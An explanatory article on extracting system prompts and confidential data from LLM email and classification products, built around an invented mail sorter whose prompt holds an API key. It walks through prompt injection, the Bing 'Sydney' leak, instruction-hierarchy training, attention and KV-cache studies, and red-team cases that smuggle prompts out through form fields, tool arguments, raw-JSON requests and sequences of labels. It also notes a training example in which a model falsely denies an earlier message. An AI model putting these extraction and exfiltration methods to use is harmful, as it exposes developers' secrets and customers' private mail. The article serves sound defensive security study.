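# Extracting system prompts and confidential data from LLM-based classification and email products

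## What an LLM product sends to its model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text. Many email products now use one to label incoming messages, summarise a mailbox or draft replies. The product's developer steers the model with written instructions called the system prompt. The product places this prompt before the user's text each time it calls the model, and customers do not normally see it.

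Given suitable input from a customer, a model may reproduce its system prompt, word for word or in substance, including anything confidential the developer wrote there. In an email product, most of the text comes from strangers, who can write messages meant for the model rather than the mailbox owner. The same call to the model may also include the owner's private correspondence.

### The example mail sorter

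The example mail sorter is an invented product that a small company sells to other businesses. It labels each incoming message as phishing, spam, urgent or normal and adds a one-sentence reason, which the customer sees beside the label. The customer can also type a request for a summary of the mailbox.

All of this depends on a 400-word system prompt, which contains the sorting rules, a list of senders exempt from them, and an API key. An API key is a password-like string that identifies one piece of software to another. This one belongs to the company's account with an outside service that rates web domains for fraud. The developer put it in the prompt so the model could include it in lookup requests.

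The prompt is also hard-coded (a term used in the vulnerability record for EmailGPT, an email assistant). It is written into the product's source code, so the model receives the same 400 words for every customer and every message.

### How one call comes together

Suppose an email arrives from an unknown address. The mail sorter's code builds a list of messages for the model. Each message has content and a role, which is a tag for where the content came from. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public statement of how its models should behave, lists five roles: system for text that OpenAI adds, developer for the builder of the application, user for the end user, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for the output of other programs. These names can be confusing, because the developer message is what people normally call the "system prompt", as OpenAI notes in its guide to harmony, the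 message format of its gpt-oss models.

The email has no role of its own. OpenAI's user role covers what end users type and also serves as "a catch-all" for other data that the model is to receive. The mail sorter's code inserts the email into a short template and sends the result as a user message, so a stranger's text reaches the model under the same role as the paying customer's. The Model Spec lets developers mark a chunk of content as untrusted text, though doing so takes some care.

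The product also sends descriptions of tools, which are programs that the model can request the application to run, such as the mail sorter's domain lookup. The model receives only a written description of each tool, giving its name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a page of developer documentation, recommends at least three or four sentences per tool. According to the same page, Anthropic's software combines the tool definitions, the tool configuration and any system prompt from the developer into a single system prompt, with some standard text of its own around them. OpenAI may also insert system messages that the developer does not know about. A person who extracts a product's "system prompt" may therefore get paragraphs that nobody at the product's company wrote.

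When the customer asks for a summary, the code also fetches recent messages from the mailbox and adds them. Developers call this step retrieval, and a staff handbook or a customer record can enter by the same route. The context is the sum of all these parts, everything that the model reads in one call. For the mail sorter it looks roughly like this, from top to bottom:

| Part | Who wrote it | When sorting one email | When summarising the mailbox |
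|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's text | The company that runs the model | Date, format for tool calls | The same |
| Tool description | The developer | The domain lookup | The same |
| System prompt | The developer | 400 words: rules, exempt senders, API key | The same 400 words |
| User message | The developer's template, with someone else's text in the gap | One email from an outside sender | The customer's request |
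| Retrieved documents | Everyone who writes to the customer | None | Recent messages |
| Tool result | The lookup service | A domain's rating, if the model asked for one | Usually none |
| Output | The model | A label and a one-sentence reason | A summary |

Anthropic puts tool definitions before the developer's prompt, while OpenAI's harmony format puts them after it. The product sends the API key in both cases, even with summary calls that don't need it.

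The parts of the context are less separate than a table with ruled lines suggests. Before the model processes anything, software flattens the list into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds special marker tokens where a message begins or ends. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, states: "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens, though!" The markers are a convention that each model learned in training. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models, fine-tuned from the same base model, that use different markers and would perform far worse with the wrong ones.

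Roles carry a ranking. In OpenAI's scheme, a developer's instructions override a user's, and instructions inside tool output or quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked role grants it. A model that followed this ranking would therefore not obey instructions in a hostile email. OpenAI trains its models toward this behavior but says its production models do not yet fully match the document that describes it.

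The model then continues the flattened sequence. For the mail sorter, the continuation has to be a label and a sentence in a fixed format, since ordinary code reads it next. The model can also write a tool call, stopping at a marker that signals the call. The application then runs the lookup, appends the answer and sends the whole sequence back to the model. One incoming email may require two or three model calls, each with the 400 words at the front. Any route by which model output reaches someone is an output channel. The mail sorter's four output channels are the label, the reason, the summary and the lookup request.

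### Why developers fix the prompt, and what they put in it

The model doesn't retain the developer's instructions between calls, so the product has to send them every time. A developer could assemble them separately for each customer, but fixing them in the code is simpler and makes the product more reliable to engineer. The code that reads the model's answer is written to handle exactly four labels. The company can test a fixed text with the rest of the program, and when a customer complains about a label, it knows which instructions produced it. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the system prompt to the core program logic of traditional software, with the model as a general-purpose engine that executes it. The comparison is nearly literal for the mail sorter, since its 400-word prompt is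 most of what the company built.

Such prompts can also contain database credentials, a bank's daily transaction limit, the criteria by which a chatbot refuses requests, or an administrator's permissions. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* lists these examples to illustrate what can go wrong, but gives no count of how often they occur. OWASP is a non-profit that works on software security, and the entry is part of its list of the top ten risks for LLM applications.

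Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms and extracted system prompts from 1,064 of them. Every prompt contained the application's task description and operating rules. Workflow details, such as the names of tools and their parameters, appeared in 5.1 percent, material from private documents in 4.7 percent, and personal details of the developer, including home addresses, in 2.9 percent. Access secrets such as API keys appeared in 1.6 percent, or about 17 applications. As in the mail sorter, the developer of one of these, a popular travel planner, had made the mistake of writing the key for a mapping service into the prompt so that the model could plan routes.

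By that measure, the rules the mail sorter sends to its model are typical, but including an API key is a rare mistake. However, the sampled applications come from public stores and agent-building platforms, so a commercial email product with a security team may well differ.

Prompts also grow as developers add rules to correct the model's behavior. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, a commentary on instructions that Anthropic itself published, software developer Simon Willison (2025) observed that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model used to do before somebody forbade them. The mail sorter's list of exempt senders could easily have started that way. A payroll provider's notices might have landed in the spam folder, leading several customers to complain and the developer to add a line exempting that sender.

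### Injection and extraction

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its developer's instructions. It is usually called direct when the product's user types the text, and indirect when the text is in material the model reads, such as a stranger's email or a web page. Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* relays an early demonstration of the indirect kind against Microsoft's chatbot, which could see the pages open in a user's browser if the user allowed it. Text planted in one of those pages made the chatbot act as a con artist, seeking out the user's personal information and exfiltrating it (moving it to where the attacker could read it).

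Prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal its system prompt, or reconstructing the prompt from the model's outputs. When extraction succeeds, an outsider learns the prompt or its substance, which is called a prompt leak. Writers often conflate extraction with prompt injection. For example, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, treats prompt leaking as one of two forms of prompt injection. The other is goal hijacking, in which the attacker replaces the model's task with another.

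It is clearer to treat injection as a method and extraction as an aim, because each can occur without the other. An email whose text causes the mail sorter to label a fraud "normal" is an injection that extracts nothing. A customer who sends fifty harmless test messages to the mailbox and records the labels may work out most of the rules without injecting anything. OWASP considers it almost certain that attackers can learn many of a product's restrictions just by using it and watching the results.

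Researchers have studied extraction for nearly as long as commercial LLM products have existed. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) tested "prompt leaking" on GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model, using short handwritten inputs against 35 application prompts. The best wording extracted the prompt in 23.6 percent of attempts and the worst in 2.9 percent, while goal hijacking reached 58.6 percent. GPT-3 is now obsolete and these rates are out of date, but the sensitivity to wording is still relevant. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) recounts how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, obtained Bing Chat's instructions in February 2023, one day after Microsoft unveiled it. The instructions gave the chatbot the codename Sydney and told it not to disclose the name. Another line, reproduced by Willison (2023), told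 Sydney to refuse requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". A second student, Marvin von Hagen, got the same text by another method, which made it unlikely that the model had invented it, and Microsoft confirmed within the week that the text was genuine. By then Liu's original input had stopped working, but he had found another that worked.

### What can leak from the mail sorter

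The leaked Bing text was almost entirely instructions. The mail sorter's context contains more than instructions, and which part leaks matters a lot.

If the instructions leak, an outsider learns the product's rules, such as what counts as phishing and which senders skip the check. The company can rewrite the instructions, but it will still send the new version to the model, so an attacker can try to extract that too.

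The API key is a secret written into the instructions, so whoever extracts the full prompt also gets the key. The remedy is different, though, because the company can quickly cancel the key and issue another. It can keep the new key in application code, which would add it to each lookup request after the model has produced the rest. The model would never receive the new key, so nobody could extract it from the model. OWASP also treats a password in a prompt as sensitive data that should not be there, regardless of what happens to the surrounding wording.

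Other people's data is the mail itself. The product adds it to the context with each call, outside the system prompt, and it differs between customers. A sorting call contains one email, and any attacker is usually its sender. A summary call contains dozens, so a hostile message can share the context with a lawyer's letter and a bank statement, which, unlike a password, can't be replaced once leaked.

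These categories sometimes overlap. The exempt-sender list is a set of instructions, but it also reveals which senders the company trusts. The private documents that Yang and colleagues found in system prompts were also other people's data.

### The customer and the outside sender

Whether any of this is dangerous depends on the threat model, a description of what the system protects, from whom, and what the attacker can do. In Yang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker wants the system prompt. The attacker has no inside knowledge and uses only the application's public interface, but can send any number of queries and see every answer.

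In the mail sorter, that attacker is the customer, who types summary requests and reads labels, reasons and summaries. The customer can also send email to the mailbox from a private address, and so can use both kinds of injection. The customer can already read everything in the mailbox, but not the company's rules, exempt list or key.

An outside sender is in a much weaker position. This attacker can email the model text of any length, as often as the upstream spam filter permits, but normally can't see the output, even if it contains the model's instructions, because the label and the reason appear on the customer's screen. The attacker therefore needs an output channel that leads out of the customer's account. A successful attack could expose more, however, because the data within reach includes the customer's mail.

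The model cannot reliably tell which parts of its output a user will see. OpenAI notes that in applications built on its interface, the model cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer, or how its output relates to what that user sees. If the model gives a reason with a label, that reason could be shown to the customer, written to a log file or discarded.

The same person can also be a customer and an outside sender at different times. A fraudster who wants to get past the mail sorter can buy a subscription and take their time extracting the prompt from their own account. The prompt is hard-coded, so the same 400 words sort everyone else's mail. The fraudster gets the rules and the key this way, but not anyone else's messages.

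## Why a model repeats instructions it was told to keep

Suppose the mail sorter's developer reads about Sydney and adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the model never to disclose its instructions. The sentence is easy to add and often helps, but it is only more text in the context, and the model still needs the other 400 words on every call to sort mail. The developer has to rely on the model's training to make it use those instructions for every answer without ever repeating them.

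### One sequence for instructions and data

Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write out what the model computes. Call the tokens of the system prompt s₁ to sₙ, the tokens of the user's message q₁ to qₘ, and the tokens of the response r₁, r₂ and so on. The probability of a whole response is the product, over all its tokens, of

P(rₜ | s₁, …, sₙ, q₁, …, qₘ, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

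Each new token depends on the developer's text, the user's text and the answer so far, which all appear in one list to the right of the bar. Nothing in the formula makes the developer's tokens (s) binding or the user's tokens (q) harmless, and the marker tokens between messages are just more entries in the list.

Other kinds of software separate trusted instructions from everything else. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) compares an LLM to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, where a program may do anything to the machine. Real operating systems keep ordinary programs out of that mode. Programmers likewise prevent SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form, by ensuring that the database never treats the visitor's input as a command. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction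 Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the common diagnosis of prompt injection is that LLMs lack any mechanism for telling instructions from data.

That diagnosis is a little too strong if it means that models treat all text alike. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models learn to rank some text above other text even from data that wasn't designed to teach this. Much of their training text consists of chat logs and records of software agents at work, where the assistant nearly always does what the system message asks, so the model learns to follow text that comes after a system marker.

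Attackers can exploit this by forging the markers. *When Context Gets Root* cites two attacks, ChatInject and Phantom, that make tool output or retrieved text look as if it came from a more privileged role. A developer can cause a similar problem by accident. The mail sorter puts a stranger's email into a user message, and a model that learned to trust users over tools will probably give the email more weight than it would give the same words in a tool result.

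### Training a ranking into the model

Model providers have responded by deliberately teaching models the ranking. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which a lower-ranked message either agreed or conflicted with a higher-ranked one. For agreement, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, put the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflict, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. In a narrow task such as summarising a text, which is the same kind of task as sorting email, they counted every instruction inside the text as a conflict.

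They also wrote examples for prompt extraction. In these, the model should refuse explicit requests for the system prompt or a secret in it, but still answer ordinary questions, such as whether it has a browser tool. In one example, the correct answer was to falsely claim that there was no earlier message.

The team then tried extraction attempts from an existing collection, counting a leak when the output contained more than half of the prompt's words. They report a 63 percent improvement in defence. Resistance to password theft also improved, although the team had left such attempts out of the training data. Training worked far better than writing the ranking into the system prompt. However, the trained model refused harmless questions about its own prompt more often, and the team thought their models "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

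GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but OpenAI has continued this work on newer models. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a procedure. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go down the ranks in order: system, developer, user, tool. Let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response lies in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

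If the mail sorter's developer forbids disclosing the prompt, the model should not follow a customer's request to see it, because no response can satisfy both of them. The model should still write the summary in French if the customer asks, since that doesn't conflict with the developer's instructions.

Each training task pairs a higher-ranked instruction with a short Python program that checks whether a response obeyed it. In some tasks, the model must keep its system message, a PIN or a password secret. A second model, acting as the attacker, writes the lower-ranked message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it based on the result.

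A model can score well on such tasks by refusing whenever it sees the word "password", so Guo and colleagues added harmless requests that look forbidden. When they left these out, the average score on tests for needless refusal fell from 0.950 to 0.831.

With the full set of tasks, the average robustness of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent across 16 tests. Many of these tests use stored attacks, which can flatter a model. On attacks saved from Gandalf, a public game in which players try to talk a model out of a password, GPT-5-Mini already resisted 98 or 99 percent before the extra training. People who could revise their attempts did much better against it. Guo and colleagues hired 127 remote workers for this and paid bounties for success:

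| Model under attack | Attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| The same model after hierarchy training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| The trained model, with a second call checking each output | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Hiding the system message was only one of the 19 types of task the workers attacked, so the figures apply to the ranking in general and may not match the rate for prompt extraction.

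Even so, they show why a low failure rate is a poor guarantee of secrecy. If every attempt had an independent 0.4 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 55 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some prompts are much harder to extract than others and people learn from their failures, but repetition clearly favours the attacker. Cutting the rate from 1.5 to 0.4 percent removes most of the damage when the harm happens afresh each time, as with a rude reply, but a single leak is enough to expose a hard-coded prompt.

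Attackers can also improve through training. Guo and colleagues froze the improved model and trained another model to attack it using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. The attacker's success rate started low and rose throughout training, but the output check slowed the rise.

This research is still moving quickly. In June 2026, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* claimed that no published method trained more than three or four ranks of instructions, and it proposed five. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes two text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each to produce an exact pair of responses for training. Methods like these may well reduce the failure rate further, but they all still train a tendency to favor higher-ranked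 instructions, and the model still receives all its input as one sequence.

### Two ways the training fails

Most explanations of these failures go back to *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. The paper describes two types of failure behind jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model break its provider's safety rules. Both types apply to confidentiality with little change.

*Jailbroken* calls one of them competing objectives. A provider trains a model to follow instructions, to be useful and to avoid harm, and some inputs make these aims conflict. One family of attacks in the paper includes an instruction to begin the answer with an eager agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. Every later token then depends on that agreement, as in the formula above, which makes a refusal unlikely.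 Another family discourages the model from refusing at all.

The mail sorter has competing objectives even when nobody attacks it. Its developer told it to give a one-sentence reason with each label, and later told it not to reveal the rules. Suppose a customer asks why a fraudulent invoice from the payroll provider's address was labeled "normal". The accurate reason, that the sender is on the exempt list, would leak part of the prompt, but a vague one would leave the customer without an explanation for the mistake.

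Mismatched generalisation, the other failure type, occurs because a model learns its general abilities from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore understand requests in forms that the refusal examples never covered. A model might refuse a plain English request for its instructions but supply them in a rare language or as part of a story. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests this idea by combining attack techniques that a model can resist individually, on the hypothesis that safety training did not cover the combination.

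Separate filters can have the same gap. Yang and colleagues tested DataSentinel, a detector trained to spot injected commands, on their collection of extraction queries, and it caught 38.3 percent. The detector had learned to look for commands to abandon the task, but some of the queries it missed contained only mild requests to repeat earlier text.

The effect of a confidentiality instruction varies widely between models. Das and colleagues added one to the system prompts of five models and attacked them with three kinds of query, using three collections of prompts. For GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, extraction fell to zero, from between 29 and 99 percent without the instruction. Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter open model from Google, still leaked between 65 and 75 percent of its prompts. Falcon-3, another small open model, leaked 1.4 percent of one collection and 79 percent of another. These numbers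 need some caution because the results with the instruction in place are identical to the second decimal for all three kinds of attack, in every row of the table, which would be a strange coincidence if the attacks were run separately. The differences between models are large enough that they probably hold despite this problem, but all five models are now old.

Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation are useful descriptions, but they are not much help in predicting which wording will work. Almost any successful extraction can be made to fit one or the other afterwards. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and says the specific reasons for failure are not sufficiently understood.

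### Attention drift

Yang and colleagues found that about 52 percent of the leaking applications in their survey already contained an instruction to keep the prompt private, so they looked at what happened to that instruction inside the model while it was answering.

Their analysis concerns attention, the step in which a model mixes information from earlier tokens to work out the next one. The model holds a list of numbers, called a key, for each earlier token. For the token it is about to produce, it computes another list, called a query (this has nothing to do with the user's query). The score ℓᵢ of an earlier token i is the dot product of the query q with that token's key kᵢ, divided by the square root of d, the length of the lists. It is high when the two lists point in the same direction. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

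aᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ), where ℓᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

The exponential can turn a moderate lead in score into a large lead in weight. If a confidentiality instruction has 50 tokens with a score of 0 each, and an attacker's request has 50 tokens with a score of 2 each, the instruction gets 50 × exp(0) = 50 shares and the request gets 50 × exp(2) ≈ 369. The request therefore gets about 88 percent of the attention the two receive together, compared with half if their scores were equal.

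For the experiment, Yang and colleagues used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Mistral. They combined 10 system prompts, 100 confidentiality instructions and 200 attack queries in every possible way, which gave 200,000 test cases per model. GPT-4.1 then picked out the clear leaks and the clear refusals. For each of these the researchers computed the defense attention ratio:

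DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

A_def is the average attention from the output tokens to a token of the confidentiality instruction, and A_adv is the same average for a token of the attack. Both are measured in the model's last layer. In the worked case above, the ratio is 0.12.

In all three models, the ratio tended to be lower when the prompt leaked than when the model refused. The difference was already there at the first output token. Yang and colleagues use the term "attention drift" for this shift away from the defensive instruction.

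They then traced where the difference arises. The model's internal representations of the two groups of tokens were about equally strong, but the keys differed slightly in the attack's favour, the scores differed clearly, and the gap was much wider after softmax. They propose two causes. In query-key alignment bias, the query reflects the model's next task, answering the latest message, so that message's keys fit it better than the keys of a standing prohibition. In softmax amplification, the exponential then enlarges this lead.

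The alignment part is plausible. The amplification part fits the published numbers less well. Most scores in both groups are negative, and the derivation treats these tokens as negligible. What remains is the fraction ρ of tokens whose score is zero or above, and the mean μ of those scores. For two groups of equal size, the attack's attention relative to the instruction's is then approximately

exp(μ_adv − μ_def) × ρ_adv / ρ_def

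In the Llama-2 model, the mean scores are 0.335 for the attack and 0.242 for the instruction, and the fractions are 1.54 and 1.39 percent. The exponential of the difference in means is 1.10 and the ratio of the fractions is 1.11. Multiplying them shows that the attack gets about 1.2 times as much attention as the instruction. The same calculation gives 1.2 for Llama-3.1 and 1.6 for Mistral. The attack would then take between 54 and 62 percent of the shared attention, well below the 88 percent in the worked case, because the exponential is nearly linear for score differences of about 0.1 and amplifies them very little.

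If a typical leak involves a much bigger gap than this, the gap probably comes from something the averages don't show, perhaps a few tokens with very high scores. Ignoring the negative scores is also risky because so few tokens in the Llama-2 model have non-negative scores. Under the derivation, the rest are guaranteed to be negligible only if all their scores are well below about −4.

The abstract describes drift as a root cause of leakage, but the body of the paper states only that leakage "correlates" with it. The comparison groups answers by outcome. A model that is about to refuse may attend to the confidentiality instruction because it contains the wording for the refusal, after earlier layers have already determined that the model will refuse. The ratio also omits attention to the rest of the system prompt, which is the text a leaking model copies.

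The closest thing to a causal test is an experiment with AREA, the defence that Yang and colleagues built on this finding. AREA trains a soft prompt (a learned sequence of numerical vectors) partly to pull attention back to the instruction. Llama-3.1 leaked more when they removed that part of the training, and slightly more still when they instead removed the part that trains the refusal directly. Attention to the instruction may therefore help prevent leaks, but the experiment falls well short of showing that drift is their main cause.

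### Compressing the model's stored context

A more direct test is to remove parts of the confidentiality instruction and observe the effect. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* while studying a technique for saving memory.

While a model writes, software stores the key of every earlier token and its value, which is the information the token contributes to the mix. This store, called the KV cache, saves the model from recomputing the keys and values at each step. It grows with the context and takes up a lot of memory, so engineers have devised ways to compress it by deleting entries, which are chosen by a rule called an eviction policy. A hard-coded prompt is an obvious candidate for compression because an operator can compress it once and reuse the result for every message. The full prompt remains in the source code, but the model can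 no longer attend to the tokens whose entries were deleted.

Chen and colleagues tested five eviction policies on two open models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. They took system prompts from 541 items in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a required language or format, and added a confidentiality instruction to each. They compressed only the system prompt, then measured how well the model carried out its task and how much it leaked when asked directly to repeat its instructions. They scored leakage by ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the task instruction's words that appear in the output in the original order.

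Very little leaked under light compression. Leakage rose as compression increased, most sharply under a policy called StreamingLLM, while the models generally still performed the task well. At very high compression, leakage fell again because too little of the prompt remained for the model to repeat. Leakage is therefore worst at intermediate compression, where a product still seems to work. If someone compressed the mail sorter's prompt this far, the labels could stay correct and the developer's usual tests would pass.

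Compliance with the confidentiality instruction fell first, largely because of the instruction's position in the prompt. StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones, and deletes those in between. SnapKV uses the last few tokens to choose which earlier ones to keep. The confidentiality instruction came before the task, so both policies deleted more of it than of the task. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order, task performance fell quickly instead, although the results were not an exact reversal. Position was not the only cause. Another policy, K-Norm, deleted entries from both parts almost evenly and still caused a lot of leakage, apparently because it deleted the wrong ones.

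They also tried two repairs that left the total compression unchanged. Whitelisting forces the policy to keep the words of the confidentiality instruction that forbid disclosure and give the refusal sentence. Fair eviction keeps the same proportion of each part. To compare them, the researchers averaged the gain in task accuracy and the drop in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and then averaged that score over compression levels from 40 to 70 percent. For StreamingLLM on Llama 3, whitelisting scored 0.20 and fair eviction 0.22. The other policies had less to gain. SnapKV scored about 0.05 with either repair, and K-Norm scored 0.001 with whitelisting.

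This is better evidence of cause than the attention ratios, because the researchers changed which tokens the model could attend to and this changed the leakage. It makes a good case that a confidentiality instruction works only while the model can attend to the right parts of it. An attack on an uncompressed prompt might still succeed in some other way. The experiments also covered only fixed prompts compressed in advance, on two fairly small models, and did not measure how many commercial services compress prompts this way. A developer who rents a model may be unable to find out whether the provider does.

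Chen and colleagues also tested prompts full of examples for sorting questions into categories, a task much like the mail sorter's. Prompts of 1,000 to 2,000 words gave results similar to the earlier ones. Prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 words leaked heavily even without compression, although the researchers had switched to a longer and more forceful confidentiality instruction. The mail sorter's prompt has only 400 words, but a developer could easily reach that length by adding fifty short sample emails to improve its accuracy.

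## Which outputs can carry the instructions out

A model that repeats its prompt reveals it only if the product passes the output on to someone. The mail sorter's output channels, and the chats, forms and files of other email products, differ in who can read them and how much text they can hold. These differences largely determine how much work an extraction takes.

### Who reads each output, and how much fits

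A free-text reply can hold the most text. The mail sorter's 400-word prompt is about 2,400 characters long, which fits in one chat answer or drafted email, or in a few if the product limits their length. The person who typed the request normally reads the answer, and if somebody sends a drafted email, the recipient reads it too.

The mailbox summary has about as much room and goes only to the customer. The reason field holds less if the mail sorter's code cuts each reason off at one sentence of about 150 characters, in which case extracting the whole prompt takes 16 reasons. If the developer only told the model to write one sentence, the model may ignore that limit, and the field may hold as much as a summary.

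Instructions can also leak through the web page that displays the model's reply. *From Prompt to Pwned*, the security company Quarkslab's account of testing a chatbot for patients, describes a page that ran code from the model's reply. The testers got a script to run this way in their own conversation. Scripts can often send data to other machines, so someone other than the user may receive it too.

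Structured data consists of named fields with values, often in JSON format, and is meant for other software. The page may not display every field, but customers can often inspect the full response their browser received. A field can also carry text that has nothing to do with its name. Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* describes an administrative assistant that could not chat freely. The model chose one of several set tasks, such as adding a user, and filled in the form for it, while the chat window showed only a fixed template. Praetorian's testers got the model to write its system prompt into the form's email field, encoded and about 100 characters at a time, until they had all of it. At that rate, the mail sorter's prompt would take 24 rounds. If the form accepted only valid email addresses, each round would carry less text, but the prompt could still leak because the part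 before the @ sign can hold dozens of characters.

Tool arguments are the inputs that the model writes for a tool, and they go to the application and often on to an outside company. The mail sorter's lookup request contains a domain name, which can be up to 253 characters long, so ten requests could carry the prompt with hyphens in place of spaces. The customer doesn't see these requests, but the lookup service receives them and may log them. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* describes a worse case, in which a web page summariser encodes private data and sends it to an attacker because nothing checks the model's output. An outside sender would need a route like this to receive the prompt.

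A generated file or image can contain the entire system prompt, which anyone who opens it can then read. This happened with The Librarian, an AI assistant whose prompt leaked in an image and a document. A filter that searches chat replies for the prompt's words would not detect them in an image.

| Output | Who can read it | Room in one output | Fewest outputs for 2,400 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
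| Free-text reply | The person who asked, and the recipient of a sent draft | Thousands of characters | 1 or a few |
| Summary | The customer | Thousands of characters | 1 or a few |
| Reason field | The customer | About 150 characters, if code enforces it | 16 |
| Structured data | The application, and users who inspect the response | Varies; about 100 characters in Praetorian's case | 24 at that size |
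| Tool argument | The application and the outside service | Up to 253 characters for a domain name | 10 |
| File or image | Whoever opens it | Thousands of characters | 1 |
| Label | The customer | 2 bits | 1,200 |

### Four labels at two bits each

Suppose the developer removes the reason and the summary, so that the customer sees only "phishing", "spam", "urgent" or "normal". A sequence of these labels can still encode a sentence, even though a single label is too short to contain one.

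A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so a label carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. English contains fewer bits per character than its alphabet would allow, because a reader can often guess what comes next. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess successive letters of a text and in 1951 published an estimate of roughly 1 bit per character. By that figure the prompt contains about 2,400 bits:

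2,400 characters × 1 bit per character ÷ 2 bits per label = 1,200 messages

This is a lower bound because it assumes that the model complies perfectly with every message and compresses the prompt as tightly as possible before encoding it. A cruder code would use three labels for each character, which gives 4³ = 64 combinations, enough for the letters, the digits and some punctuation. That would take 7,200 messages.

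Mistakes raise the number further. If the model gives a wrong label with probability p, and each of the three wrong labels is equally likely, the most that one label can carry is

C = 2 − H(p) − p log₂ 3, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, C is 1.37 bits and the minimum rises to about 1,750 messages. If 50 percent are wrong, C is 0.21 bits and the minimum is about 11,600. At 75 percent, the labels are random and carry no information.

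A customer could send 1,200 emails to their own mailbox, although the company might well notice a long run of messages with senseless labels. The API key is a much easier target, because a random key of 40 letters and digits contains 40 × log₂ 62 ≈ 238 bits, which 120 labels can carry. Restricting the output to a label therefore makes copying the prompt tedious, but does much less to protect a short secret inside it.

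### A change of format

Developers can also misjudge which outputs count as confidential. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a red-team exercise, an attack that a company commissions against its own system. Quarkslab's testers made more than two hundred attempts against a client's pre-production customer-support assistant.

The testers' first 129 attempts failed. They took a dozen forms, including requests embedded in legitimate questions, role-play and fake debugging output, but each one asked the assistant to reveal something about itself. The testers then tried requests that imposed an output format instead of asking for information. Attempt 130, the first of these, also failed, but attempt 131 got something back.

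The testers did not extract the system prompt, but they obtained almost everything around it, including tool calls with their arguments, retrieved documents with their metadata, and the output of the safety classifier, which flags risky messages. They also obtained internal procedures for support staff and learned how the assistant distributed questions among several specialised agents.

El Yadini blames the design. The assistant's guardrail was a passage in the system prompt that governed which questions the model refused. A customer's question about their own insurance claim is legitimate in any format, so the model had no reason to refuse it. But the model had to read a tool's raw output to answer, and when asked for raw data, it returned that output instead of describing it. A check on the answer could have caught this, and El Yadini considers output filtering the only reliable fix.

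It would be hard to train a model out of this behaviour because developers constantly ask models for structured data, as the mail sorter does with every message.

The published demonstration is a laboratory reconstruction. To protect the client, Quarkslab built a support assistant for an invented health insurer, with five agents, four tools and four fictional internal procedures. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini because the testers never learned which model the client used. El Yadini says the lab shows the mechanism, not the success rates. Its server is designed to return the model's output unchecked, so its leaks don't show how common the fault is. The evidence from a real product is one firm's account of one assistant, though 129 failures followed by a success on the second attempt of a new kind are hard to explain by chance.

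The same fault would be worse in the mail sorter, because its lookup requests include the API key as a tool argument. A customer who obtained the tool calls would have the key, even if the model disclosed none of its instructions.

### Working backwards from probabilities

An attacker can sometimes recover a prompt without getting the model to copy any of it. The model's outputs depend on its prompt, so another model can learn to infer the prompt from those outputs. Researchers call this language model inversion.

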